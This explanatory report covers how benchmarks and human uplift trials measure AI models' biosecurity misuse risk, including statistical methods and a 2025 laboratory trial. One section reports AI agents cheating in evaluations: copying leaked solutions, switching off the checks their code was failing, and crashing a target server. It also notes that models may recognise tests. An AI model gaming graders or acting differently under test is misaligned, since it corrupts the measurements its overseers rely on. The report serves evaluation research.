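A model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question correctly without knowing the subject. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest option was correct in 42% of the questions in the biology part of WMDP, so always picking it would beat random guessing by 17 percentage points. Options such as "All of the above" were also usually correct.

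Evaluators can look for shortcuts by showing the model only the answer options, without the question. The same researchers tried this with a small Google model, Gemma 2B. They started with 172 questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options. For 39 of these, or 23%, it still chose the correct option in every ordering when they removed the question.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, applied the check to all 1,273 biology questions. Three models all chose the correct answer to 405 of them (32%) without seeing the question. If the models had guessed randomly and independently, they would all have been right on about 20 questions, or 1 in 64. The researchers removed the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a more robust version. On the full set, a model that got those 405 right and guessed at the rest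 would score about 49%.

Some of those correct choices may reflect real knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, distinguishes between models that rely on superficial cues and models that work out what the missing question must have been. Suppose the options are boiling water, iced water, vinegar and lukewarm water with a little sugar. A model could choose the last because it is the longest. It could also infer that the question is about activating yeast and use its knowledge of yeast to answer. To tell these apart, *BenchMarker* has models explain their choice and guess the original question. Only superficial cues make the score misleading, so 405 is probably an upper estimate of how many questions those three models solved that way.

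Shortcuts raise the scores of weak models most, because strong models would have known many of the answers anyway. This makes weak models look more dangerous than they are. In a test of unlearning, shortcuts can make the method look less effective than it was, because the model can still answer questions correctly about material it no longer knows.

Wrong answer keys have the opposite effect and lower the scores of the best models. If 20 of 400 answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, and the evaluator may think it still has a little to learn. A model that scores above 95% must be reproducing some of the errors, which suggests that the key was in its training data.

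Evaluators can find answers in the key that may be wrong by looking for questions on which several strong models agree with one another but disagree with the key, or on which stronger models do worse than weaker ones. Experts who have not seen the key can then answer those questions. This is hardest for tests like the VCT, because specialists agree with the key only 22% of the time on average. One more disagreement is therefore weak evidence that the key is wrong, and few people are qualified to decide which answer is right.

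### Saturation

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, shows why easy questions stop being useful. In a common version, the probability that a model with ability *θ* answers a question correctly is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The amount that the question reveals about the model's ability is *a*²*p*(1 − *p*). This is greatest when the model has an even chance of being right. If the chance rises to 98%, the question provides only about a thirteenth as much information. A benchmark with 1,000 such questions may then distinguish strong models less well than one with 100 harder ones.

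Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory to find out what newer models could do that older ones could not. Many benchmark tasks were no longer informative, but a group of harder tasks still separated the models. Recent improvements were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risk.

That finding is a reason to keep using benchmarks, provided that evaluators report the hard questions separately. An average over a whole set may barely change while a model improves a lot on the few questions that matter. But the relevance of the hard questions is a theory that the statistics can't confirm. They show which questions distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, and a question about an obscure fact may do this as well as one about a real obstacle.

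The VCT is limited in a different way, because the best models already outperform every expert who took it. At 52%, models still have plenty of room to improve, so the test can still rank them. But if a model's score rose from 52% to 70%, no human result would help explain what the improvement meant.

### Narrow coverage and hands-on skill

A benchmark covers only the topics its writers chose, and its average score can hide large differences between them. A harmless example is MedChemBench, a set of 99 problems from published drug research, introduced in OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra earned 83.3% of the available credit overall. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 推出 MedChemBench 基准，评估 AI 辅助药物研发能力* that the model earned 95.4% in the part on molecular structures but only about half in choosing compounds and predicting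 numerical properties. The overall figure would give someone who needed help choosing compounds a far too favourable impression of the model.

In misuse testing, narrow coverage can also make a risk look smaller than it is. A model may score poorly on a virology test and still be very helpful with toxins or with planning. Evaluators can find such gaps, even in a large benchmark, by listing the steps in their threat profile and counting the questions that address each one.

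Some obstacles are hard to test with written questions. Ho and Berg describe somatic tacit knowledge, the physical skill people acquire through repetition, such as handling small volumes of liquid accurately. The VCT's questions cover tacit knowledge, but the answers are still in words, so a model could explain perfectly how to hold a pipette and the person following its advice could still spoil the sample.

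How much this weakens the benchmarks depends on how often a lack of physical skill stops people. Ho and Berg think sceptics may overstate the importance of physical skill, since virologists do not seem to consider it much more important than other obstacles. The robot experiment in *ABC-Bench* suggests that automation could replace some of this skill for people with access to a robot. Ho and Berg take access to laboratories seriously as a separate objection, and found that existing evaluations hardly tested it.

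### What a score supports

A benchmark score is good evidence for comparing models if the evaluators ran them in the same way and the questions still distinguish between them. It can also help rule out weak models if the evaluators did not mistake refusals for ignorance. Ho and Berg consider a good result highly ambiguous.

A model's benchmark score does not predict how well a person will do with the model's help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study of computer-based problems, found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The study also found that the models alone often did better than the novices using them. A model's score can therefore overstate what a user gets out of it, even when the user's task is to answer the same questions. The trial by Hong and colleagues, in which participants also had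 to carry out the laboratory work, found no clear improvement in the completion rate.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, proposes that evaluators supplement the score with the main details of a threat profile, including the obstacle that the model removes. They would also report the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability or required expertise. A benchmark can provide evidence about the obstacle, but the other information has to come from other sources.

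Turner's 2026 review is mainly about how far benchmark scores are from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner, who has worked in or close to biodefence for about 15 years, considers the benchmarks alongside trials with human participants, DNA screening results and studies of unlearning. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) go further. They object to the current emphasis on fixed benchmarks and argue that safety research should focus on measuring uplift in people's ability to cause harm.

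Benchmark developers largely accept the criticism. Mueller and Donoughe, who lead SecureBio's work on AI, call it an open question how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk, and made that question a priority for 2026. Their colleagues' best reply, in *BioTIER*, is that studies with human participants are too slow and expensive to replace tests of the models themselves. *ABC-Bench* adds a practical improvement, since its tasks follow a route to harm, a program scores them, and the team checked one task in a laboratory.

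That is a good reason to run benchmarks, because developers need to notice sudden improvements between trials. It does not show that a higher score means more danger.

Researchers could test the connection directly by giving separate groups of novices models with low, medium and high benchmark scores, and checking whether success in the laboratory rises with the score. Hong and colleagues couldn't test this in their trial, because everyone in the AI group had access to the same set of models. A trial with three or four groups would need many more participants than theirs did.

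## Running a benchmark and reporting its uncertainty

Two teams can put the same questions to the same model and get different scores, because the result also depends on the prompt, the tools, the grader and the number of attempts. Keller and colleagues at NIST's AI centre say that published reports often omit the details a reader would need to judge how these choices affected the score. NIST wrote its draft AI 800-2, released in January 2026, to make benchmarking more consistent. The draft divides the work into three stages, in which evaluators first define their objective and select benchmarks, then implement and run the tests, and finally analyse and report the results.

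In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published similar advice for outside evaluators who use existing tests. Its *Best Practice* builds on NIST's draft and refers readers to it for much of the detail. It gives more specific advice on elicitation but doesn't cover how to interpret results, so evaluators still need NIST's third stage. It also leaves out agents, safeguard tests and human uplift studies. NIST covers uplift in a separate draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which it introduced in November.

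### Defining the objective and choosing the questions

Evaluators should write down what they want to learn before they run a benchmark, because the purpose determines which number they should report. A company choosing a chemistry assistant needs to know the model's typical performance, while an evaluator studying misuse needs to know its best performance, since a determined person will keep trying. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes NIST's remark that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best-case or worst-case behaviour.

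An evaluator who postpones this choice can pick the more convenient figure after seeing the scores. One sign of this is a report that gives the best of several attempts for one model and the average for another. The International Network considers it best practice to preregister, which means that evaluators document and approve their experiments and a draft of the report before they start setting up the model.

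Evaluators then define the construct they want to measure and record how each candidate benchmark relates to it. Most question sets are connected to misuse only conceptually, so evaluators have to support that connection with a threat profile and expert judgement.

Reading some of the questions is an easy way to check whether a benchmark matches its description. Evaluators should also check that the benchmark is neither saturated nor so hard that every model scores about as well as guessing would.

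Evaluators also need a reason to grade by machine. The International Network warns that automation favours abilities that are easy to score, so evaluators may measure those instead of the ability they care about. In biology, they might test facts with one right answer when their threat profile concerns someone with several possible explanations for a failed experiment.

### Getting a fair measure of what the model can do

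AI 800-2 calls elicitation "performance optimisation". Too little of it makes a capable model look weak. Signs of this often appear in the transcripts of what the model received and wrote. For example, the model may have misread the instructions or put a correct answer in the wrong format. Another sign is a large jump in the score after a small change in wording.

A score far below the developer's own figure also needs investigation. The cause may be a poor prompt or the way the hosting provider runs the model. Providers can use a shorter context window or store the weights less precisely, and either can reduce the model's abilities. The International Network suggests trying a few questions first and comparing the results with published ones.

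A fair comparison can sometimes use different prompts for different models. The International Network distinguishes between grading the answers, which evaluators should always do in the same way, and generating them. If the aim is to find out what each model can do, a prompt that works well for one model and poorly for another gives a misleading comparison. Evaluators can then adapt the prompt to each model, provided they put similar effort into all of them and record what they tried.

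Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on the same questions, and chance alone makes scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 2.2 points too high on average. Running the chosen prompt on new questions removes this excess.

To prevent this, the International Network recommends dividing a benchmark into three separate sets. Evaluators explore the model's behaviour on two to five questions, tune the prompts and settings on 70–80% of the questions, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the reported result. They should not look at this last set while tuning.

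Following this advice makes a small benchmark's score less precise. With 600 questions, the final set would contain only 120 to 180. For a model that scores 67%, the margin of error would be between ±6.9 and ±8.4 percentage points, compared with ±3.8 for all 600. The International Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more. An evaluator who can find a good prompt with 100 questions could report on the other 500, with a margin of about ±4.1 points.

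The way evaluators combine repeated attempts also changes the result. Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly 40% of the time, and the evaluator runs it five times:

| Scoring rule | Expected score on the question |
|---|---|
| Average of the five attempts | 40% |
| Correct if most attempts are correct | 32% |
| Correct if at least one attempt is correct ("pass@5") | 92% |

All three scores describe the same model. Pass@5 is relevant to misuse if the user can tell which attempt worked, as a programmer can by running the code. A beginner given five conflicting explanations of a failed experiment may be unable to tell which is correct, in which case pass@5 would overstate how much the model helps them.

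Missing tools can also lower a score, as they did in the US and UK pilot studies with DNA and protein sequences. Evaluators can spot this in transcripts where the model attempts by hand what a real user's model would do with code. They can then rerun a sample of questions with the tools connected to measure the effect.

Internet access is the hardest of these decisions. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that NIST considers it particularly consequential because a model with a browser may find the test answers. But a person planning misuse would have a browser too. Evaluators can report results both with and without internet access, and check the transcripts from the online run to see whether the model looked up general knowledge or the answer key.

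### Refusals counted as inability

Refusals leave a model's true score uncertain, however the evaluator counts them. Suppose a model refuses 120 of 600 questions and answers 360 of the other 480 correctly. It scores 60% if refusals count as wrong and 75% if the evaluator leaves them out. If it could have answered every refused question correctly, its score would have been 80%. Its true score could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, and adding more questions of the same kind would not narrow that range.

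Some refusals are easy to miss because the model gives a vague or incomplete answer instead of openly declining. A program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help" will not find these, so evaluators also need to read some of the low-scoring answers. The International Network acknowledges that there is no robust method for avoiding unintended refusals.

The most direct solution is for the developer to supply a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, as developers often did for CAISI. Evaluators should state which version they tested and why, and document any attempt they made to get past the safeguards and how it affected the results.

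### Contamination

A model may have memorized the answers to benchmark questions that were in its training data. If 10% of a benchmark's questions are contaminated and the model gets all of them right, an observed score of 67% corresponds to about 63% on the rest. The observed score is then almost four percentage points too high. This error is about as large as the margin of error for 600 questions, and the confidence interval does not account for it.

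Evaluators can look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on questions written before and after its training cutoff, or by rewording questions without changing their meaning. A much lower score on the new or reworded questions suggests that the model memorized some answers. Neither check is conclusive, since the new questions may be harder and some models are sensitive to wording.

Keeping the questions private, as Scale AI does with DualChem, is better protection. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. But running the test still sends the private questions to the company that hosts the model, so evaluators need to know how long that company keeps them and whether it may train on them.

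NIST launched its sequestered testbed in July 2026. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, owners of unpublished data submit it to learn how leading models perform on it, and developers submit models to learn how they compare. The first tasks, which include genomics, test scientific performance rather than misuse, but a biosecurity benchmark could work the same way.

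### Errors made by automated graders

Open questions often need a language model as the grader, and its mistakes don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose a model's answers are correct 60% of the time. The grader accepts 95% of the correct answers, but also 20% of the wrong ones because they sound convincing. The reported score is then

0.95 × 60% + 0.20 × 40% = 65%.

Rerunning the grader would probably give a similar figure even if it made systematic errors, so evaluators have to compare its decisions with those of human experts on a representative sample. They can also use several graders and measure how often the graders agree, but graders that all overrate confident prose will mark the same wrong answers as correct.

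Evaluators can also use the expert-marked sample to correct the score. In the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, they take the machine's average mark over all the answers and add the average difference on the sample (expert mark minus machine mark). In this example the experts would mark about five points lower than the machine, which brings the estimate back to 60%.

With 100 expert-marked answers and the error rates above, the correction itself has a margin of error of about ±6.4 points. A sample of that size is enough to detect a very poor grader, but not to determine whether one model is three points better than another.

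### Agents that cheat and models that recognise a test

An AI agent can sometimes get a high score without doing the task. In a CAISI research post from late 2025, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators implemented it. This definition applies whether or not the model intended to deceive anyone, and the measurement fails in both cases.

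Hamin and Edelman describe two kinds of cheating that they found by searching CAISI's old transcripts with an AI tool. In solution contamination, the agent finds the answer, for instance in an online walkthrough or a newer version of the code it is supposed to repair. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the scoring program without solving the problem, as some agents did by switching off the checks that their code was failing.

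Cheating rates were low on two public benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of security exercises, at least 0.3% of the logs contained a solution that succeeded through cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, the rates were at least 0.1% for solution contamination and 0.2% for grader gaming. The rate was higher on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where the agent succeeded in at least 4.8% of the logs by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability.

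These figures are lower bounds, because the search could miss cases, and they come from computing tasks with models about a year old. A biology benchmark can have the same weakness if the evaluators leave a reference analysis in the folder where an agent works, because the agent can copy it and receive full marks without analysing any data.

Evaluators can prevent some cheating by closing such gaps and stating clearly what the agent may do. They also need to review the transcripts, since the final score is the same whether the agent solved the task or copied the answer. NIST's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* summarises a joint paper with UK AISI on building AI tools for this review. Evaluators prepare the logs, design a scanner for a particular behaviour, check its results and improve it. The International Network adds that they should compare the scanner's findings with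 human labels, because the scanner is a kind of automated grader.

An artificial scenario or an exam-like format can reveal to some models that they are being tested, which could raise or lower their scores.

Sometimes a model states in the transcript that it appears to be in an evaluation. The International Network asks evaluators to report such remarks and discuss their effect. Comparing scores between transcripts with and without them is only a rough check, since the model may make them mostly on the strangest questions, which could also be the hardest. A model may also recognise the test without saying so, and researchers have no established way to measure that.

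### The margin of error on a score of 67%

Once the evaluators have dealt with these problems as well as they can, they still have to state how precise the score is. Some published results have no error bars at all, as Keller and colleagues point out. DualChem's size and approximate top score serve as an example here: 67% on 600 questions. If the questions are independent and the model answers each one once, the standard error is

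SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.67 × 0.33 / 600) ≈ 0.019,

where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of questions. That is 1.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the score is 67% ± 3.8, or roughly 63% to 71%. A method that produces such intervals captures the true value about 95% of the time.

Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, because *n* is under a square root. To reach ±1.9 points, the benchmark would need about 2,400 questions, each written and checked by specialists. Evaluators should do this calculation before they choose a benchmark, because 600 questions may be too few to detect an improvement of two points.

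Questions are often not independent. A benchmark may ask five questions about the same experiment, and a model that misunderstands the experiment is likely to get several of them wrong. If every group contains *m* questions and the correlation within a group is *ρ*, the interval widens by a factor of

√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

With invented figures of *m* = 5 and *ρ* = 0.2, the factor is √1.8, or about 1.34, and the margin grows from ±3.8 to about ±5.0. The 600 questions provide as much information as 333 independent ones. An evaluator who ignores the groups reports too narrow an interval, and may report a difference between models that is due to a few unusual experiments.

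Comparing two models requires a margin of error for the difference between their scores. Suppose a second model scores 63% on the same 600 independent questions. If evaluators treat the two scores as unrelated, the difference of 4 points has a margin of about ±5.4, so it could easily be chance. But the scores are related, because many questions are easy for both models or hard for both. Suppose the first model alone was right on 9% of the questions and the second alone on 5%. Using these paired results reduces the margin to about ±3.0, so the difference is larger than chance would usually produce. A report has to give results for each question, not just the totals, to allow this analysis.

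When many models are compared, some differences will look significant by chance. Thirty models make 435 pairs, and if all thirty were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would flag about 22 pairs on average. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a study of how search and other conditions affect safety benchmarks, applies a standard correction to its main tests to limit such false findings and labels the rest exploratory.

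### Accuracy on these questions and on others like them

Reporting an interval requires defining the true value it is meant to capture. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., February 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on all the questions that could have been in such a set.

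Let *p*ⱼ be the chance that the model answers question *j* correctly on one attempt. Benchmark accuracy is the average of *p*ⱼ over the *n* questions in the benchmark. Its estimate is uncertain only because the model may answer the same question differently next time. Generalized accuracy is the average over the wider population, so its estimate also depends on which questions happened to be in the benchmark. If evaluators run *n* independent questions *K* times each, the squared standard errors are

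benchmark accuracy: *W* / (*nK*)

generalized accuracy: *B* / *n* + *W* / (*nK*).

*W* is the average of *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ), which measures how inconsistently the model answers the same question. *B* is the variance of *p*ⱼ, which measures how much its chances differ between questions.

Suppose a model always answers 300 of the 600 questions correctly, always gets 96 wrong, and is right half the time on the other 204. Its average is 67%, and the margins are:

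| Number of runs per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.3 points | ±3.8 points |
| 10 | ±0.7 points | ±3.0 points |

Repeated runs can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy almost exact. They help much less with generalized accuracy, because asking the same 600 questions again provides no information about questions outside the set. The usual formula gave a margin of ±3.8 percentage points, which is right for generalized accuracy with one run but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

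In misuse testing, evaluators usually want generalized accuracy, because people planning harm won't ask the exact questions in the benchmark. Benchmark accuracy is enough for narrower purposes, such as checking whether a software update changed a model's performance on a fixed set of questions.

### The mixed model in NIST AI 800-3

Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs), a standard technique in other fields that few AI evaluators use. Here the "model" is a statistical formula fitted to the answers of many AI models at once. In its simplest form, a GLMM for benchmark answers is

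log(*p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = *θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ, with *b*ⱼ ~ N(0, *σ*²).

- *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that AI model *i* answers question *j* correctly on one attempt. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer.
- *θ*ᵢ is the ability of AI model *i*. Statisticians call it a fixed effect, because the evaluators want to know about these particular models.
- *b*ⱼ is the difficulty of question *j*. It is a random effect, meaning that the formula treats the question as a random draw from a larger population.
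- N(0, *σ*²) is the normal distribution of difficulties in that population, with mean 0 and variance *σ*². A larger *σ* means that the questions differ more.

This is the item response formula for a benchmark whose questions all separate strong and weak models equally sharply, plus the assumption about how difficulties are distributed. That assumption makes it possible to estimate performance on questions nobody has asked. A model with *θ* = 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty. If *σ* = 2, its generalized accuracy, averaged over easy and hard questions, is about 65%.

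Evaluators can add terms for other features of a test. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compares language models that answered yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers. Its formula includes a random effect for each paper to account for the possibility that a confusing paper makes all of its questions harder. The analysis found no evidence that four of the models differed from the reference model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. This doesn't show that they were equally good, because the analysis could have missed a small difference.

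Keller and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and on 22 leading language models. They used three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, when the formula fitted the data well, its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averaging but had narrower intervals.

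Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A ranking can therefore be correct for a benchmark's questions and still be weak evidence that the models would rank in the same order on another set.

The formula also showed that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly difficult for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. Experts may therefore misjudge which tasks are easy for a model, which matters for biosecurity tests that rely on a task being easier than misuse.

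Two tasks can have similar average scores even though their results vary in different ways. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83% on both a task with word problems about simple tables and a task about the validity of logical arguments. On the table task, their results varied more between questions but less when they repeated the same question. Someone who can identify the hard table questions can plan around them, whereas on the logic task, repeating a question is more likely to change the result.

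A narrower interval is an improvement only if the assumptions hold. Question difficulties may not follow a normal distribution, though evaluators can partly check this against the data. A harder problem is that experts choose questions on topics they know and find interesting, so a benchmark is rarely a random sample. Generalized accuracy then describes performance on questions that similar experts would write. Those may differ from the questions a misuser would ask, and none of the three benchmarks tests misuse.

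### What the report must state

NIST's third stage ends with qualified claims, which are conclusions that go no further than the evidence. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make results informative outside the settings of the test. Reports should therefore describe those settings in enough detail for readers to judge how far the results might apply beyond them.

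NIST also encourages evaluators to consider publishing results for individual questions, and it lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. In biology, either could reveal hazardous material or compromise a private test. Evaluators can publish the results with code numbers in place of the questions, so that others can still check the statistics, and let trusted reviewers read the transcripts.

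A reader of a biology or chemistry benchmark report should be able to find:

- the objective, the construct, the relevant threat profile, and whether the evaluators fixed them before testing;
- the version of the benchmark, the number of questions, and which ones the evaluators used for tuning;
- the exact model version, the provider, and whether safeguards were on, reduced or off;
- the prompts, tools, internet access and reasoning effort, with a record of the settings that the evaluators tried and rejected;
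- the number of attempts per question and the rule for combining them;
- the number of refusals and the score with refusals counted both ways;
- the grading method and how often it agreed with human experts;
- the checks for contamination and cheating, any remarks about being tested, and how the evaluators handled what they found;
- the score with its interval, the kind of accuracy it estimates, and how the calculation treats related questions;
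- the human or model baseline, and whether it had the same tools and time;
- the claim that the evaluators make, and the nearest stronger claim that they do not make.

In the worked example, a qualified claim might be that the model, with its safeguards off and no internet access, would answer between 62% and 72% of similar chemistry questions correctly. The stronger claim that it would help a novice complete a synthesis would need a different kind of study.

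Princeton University researchers object that accuracy, even when carefully reported, is not enough. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, running each task five times, and found that agents often produced different outcomes under identical conditions. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers want AI 800-2 to make reliability a separate objective and repeated runs a basic requirement.

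Their measure of reliability covers consistency between runs, robustness to small changes such as rewording, and predictability, meaning how well an agent's confidence predicts its failures. They also measure how serious the failures are. Wrong answer keys can distort these measures more than they distort accuracy. If the key is wrong, an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident. Predictability improved for almost every agent once the researchers used tasks without known grading errors.

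The researchers call their findings preliminary, and they tested general agent tasks rather than biology. But the objection applies to any benchmark. Two agents can both have an accuracy of 70% if one always succeeds on 70% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other has a 70% chance of success on every task. If a user needs an agent to succeed five times in a row on a randomly chosen task, the first agent has a 70% chance of doing so and the second about 17%.

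The less reliable agent may be more dangerous for misuse. With five independent attempts per task, the second agent succeeds at least once on 99.8% of tasks, while the first fails every time on 30%. This advantage disappears if the user can't recognise a success, or if one failed attempt uses up scarce materials or attracts attention. Evaluators need repeated runs to tell the two agents apart, and a threat profile to decide which is the greater concern.

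## Trials with human participants

Uplift studies measure what people do with a model, rather than what the model does on a benchmark. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without a model, give everyone the same task and the same amount of time, and compare the results. If participants chose their own group, those who picked the model might also be more motivated or better with computers, and researchers could not tell whether the model or these differences had improved their results.

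### Designing an uplift study

Appendix D.2.2 of NIST's January 2025 draft recommends that participants have the same level of expertise as the actor in the threat profile. It advises testing their skills with a short practical task at the start instead of asking them to rate themselves, since people can misjudge their own ability. Participants also need time to get used to the model and to writing prompts. Otherwise, the study measures what a first-time user gets from the model, which may be much less than a practised attacker would get.

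The control group normally has internet access. Researchers have to stop the two groups from sharing information, because a tip from the model would improve the control group's results and make the uplift look smaller.

Participants can be given a goal with no instructions, which tests planning as well as troubleshooting, or a written procedure with deliberate errors to find and fix, which tests troubleshooting alone. NIST suggests trying teams of two or three as well as individuals, since a small group may get further than one person.

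Participants should have as much time as the actor would have. If researchers compress a project of several weeks into a few hours, NIST advises them to shrink the task or allow proportionally more time. A laboratory study should also last long enough for several attempts, because people usually improve a lot after their first failures.

NIST suggests recording how fast participants work as well as whether they finish, and paying particular attention to the best performers. If a model makes no difference to 95 out of 100 beginners but lets the other five complete a project that none of them could have managed without it, the average hardly changes even though five more people are now capable of the work. To avoid being misled by a few lucky people, researchers can decide in advance to compare, say, the top tenth of each group.

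Finally, the study needs enough participants to rule out a worrying effect. NIST wants researchers to publish the calculation behind their sample size.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

Hong and colleagues followed much of this advice in the largest public trial of its kind. The few earlier public studies of hands-on laboratory work were either very short or pilots with ten or fewer participants.

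The researchers recruited people around Boston who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were in biological fields. All of them had four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and language models. Participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. The researchers gave them goals but no procedures, and they had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

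The models in the trial were strong by the usual benchmarks. Participants had access to OpenAI's o3 throughout. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, notes in a post by one of the trial's senior authors that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began and their full analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. The staff who assessed the samples did not know the group assignments. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop AI models, was one of the funders and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Its involvement is a reason to read the results with care, but the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers have published their code.

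The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Five people with the internet alone and four with models completed it. The table shows the results for every task. Some percentages were calculated from the differences and ratios in the paper. *P* is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the models as the one observed, if the models made no difference.

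| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 0.33 |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.06 |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.75 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 0.29 |
| Core sequence (cells, DNA and virus) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.76 |

The best evidence that models helped comes from growing cells, which the model group achieved about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (*P* = 0.025). This difference is suggestive, but leaving people out after random assignment can unbalance the groups, and the researchers did not correct for testing several outcomes.

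*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, describes a positive trend that was not statistically significant. The model group led at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, but this is weaker evidence than 21 independent leads would be. Anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has also passed the first three, so one early advantage can produce a lead at every step. An analysis that accounts for this estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that the models helped people get further.

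The model group sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. In the DNA task, people in the model group made their first request for materials sooner than the internet group but requested the right materials at about the same rate. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

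### How large an effect the trial could detect

Hong and colleagues expected the workflow to be much easier than it was. Based on pilot simulations, they predicted that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core sequence. They also assumed that 58.5% of the internet group would succeed at the DNA task, but only 18.4% did. Outside experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) were also too optimistic, with forecasts of 12% and 27% for the core sequence.

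Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers commonly aim for at least 80%. When *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates in the two groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

For 80% power, *z*₂ is 0.84. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, which looks for a difference in either direction, *z*₁ is 1.96. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, and this lowers *z*₁ to 1.645. If the models double the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the two-sided calculation is

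*n* = 2.8² × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066² ≈ 317,

or roughly 320 people per group. The same formula gives these approximate numbers for other effects:

| True effect of the models | Completion rate with models | People per group, two-sided test | People per group, one-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 9.2% | 1,640 | 1,290 |
| 2 times | 13.2% | 320 | 250 |
| 3 times | 19.8% | 100 | 80 |
| 5 times | 33.0% | 30 | 25 |

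With 76 and 77 people in its two groups, the trial had a good chance of detecting an effect if the models tripled the odds of completion, but would probably have missed a doubling. The researchers put its power at about 73% for a tripling and 36% for a doubling.

A doubling would mean about ten completions in the model group and five in the internet group, a difference that is not significant under the trial's test (*P* = 0.14). With five completions in the internet group, the model group would have needed at least 13 for a significant result.

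The low completion rate was the main reason the trial lacked statistical power. If 20% of the internet group had finished, as the researchers roughly expected, about 78 people per group would have been enough to detect a doubling of that rate, even with a two-sided test. A larger pilot with real beginners might have revealed the problem in time to simplify the tasks or extend the trial.

### What the result rules out

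The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not raise beginners' completion rate anywhere near the 40% that the researchers had planned for. Hong and colleagues' 95% interval for the difference, from a method suited to small counts, is −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points. This interval just includes a doubling of the completion rate, so the trial is no reassurance to anyone who would consider a doubling unacceptable.

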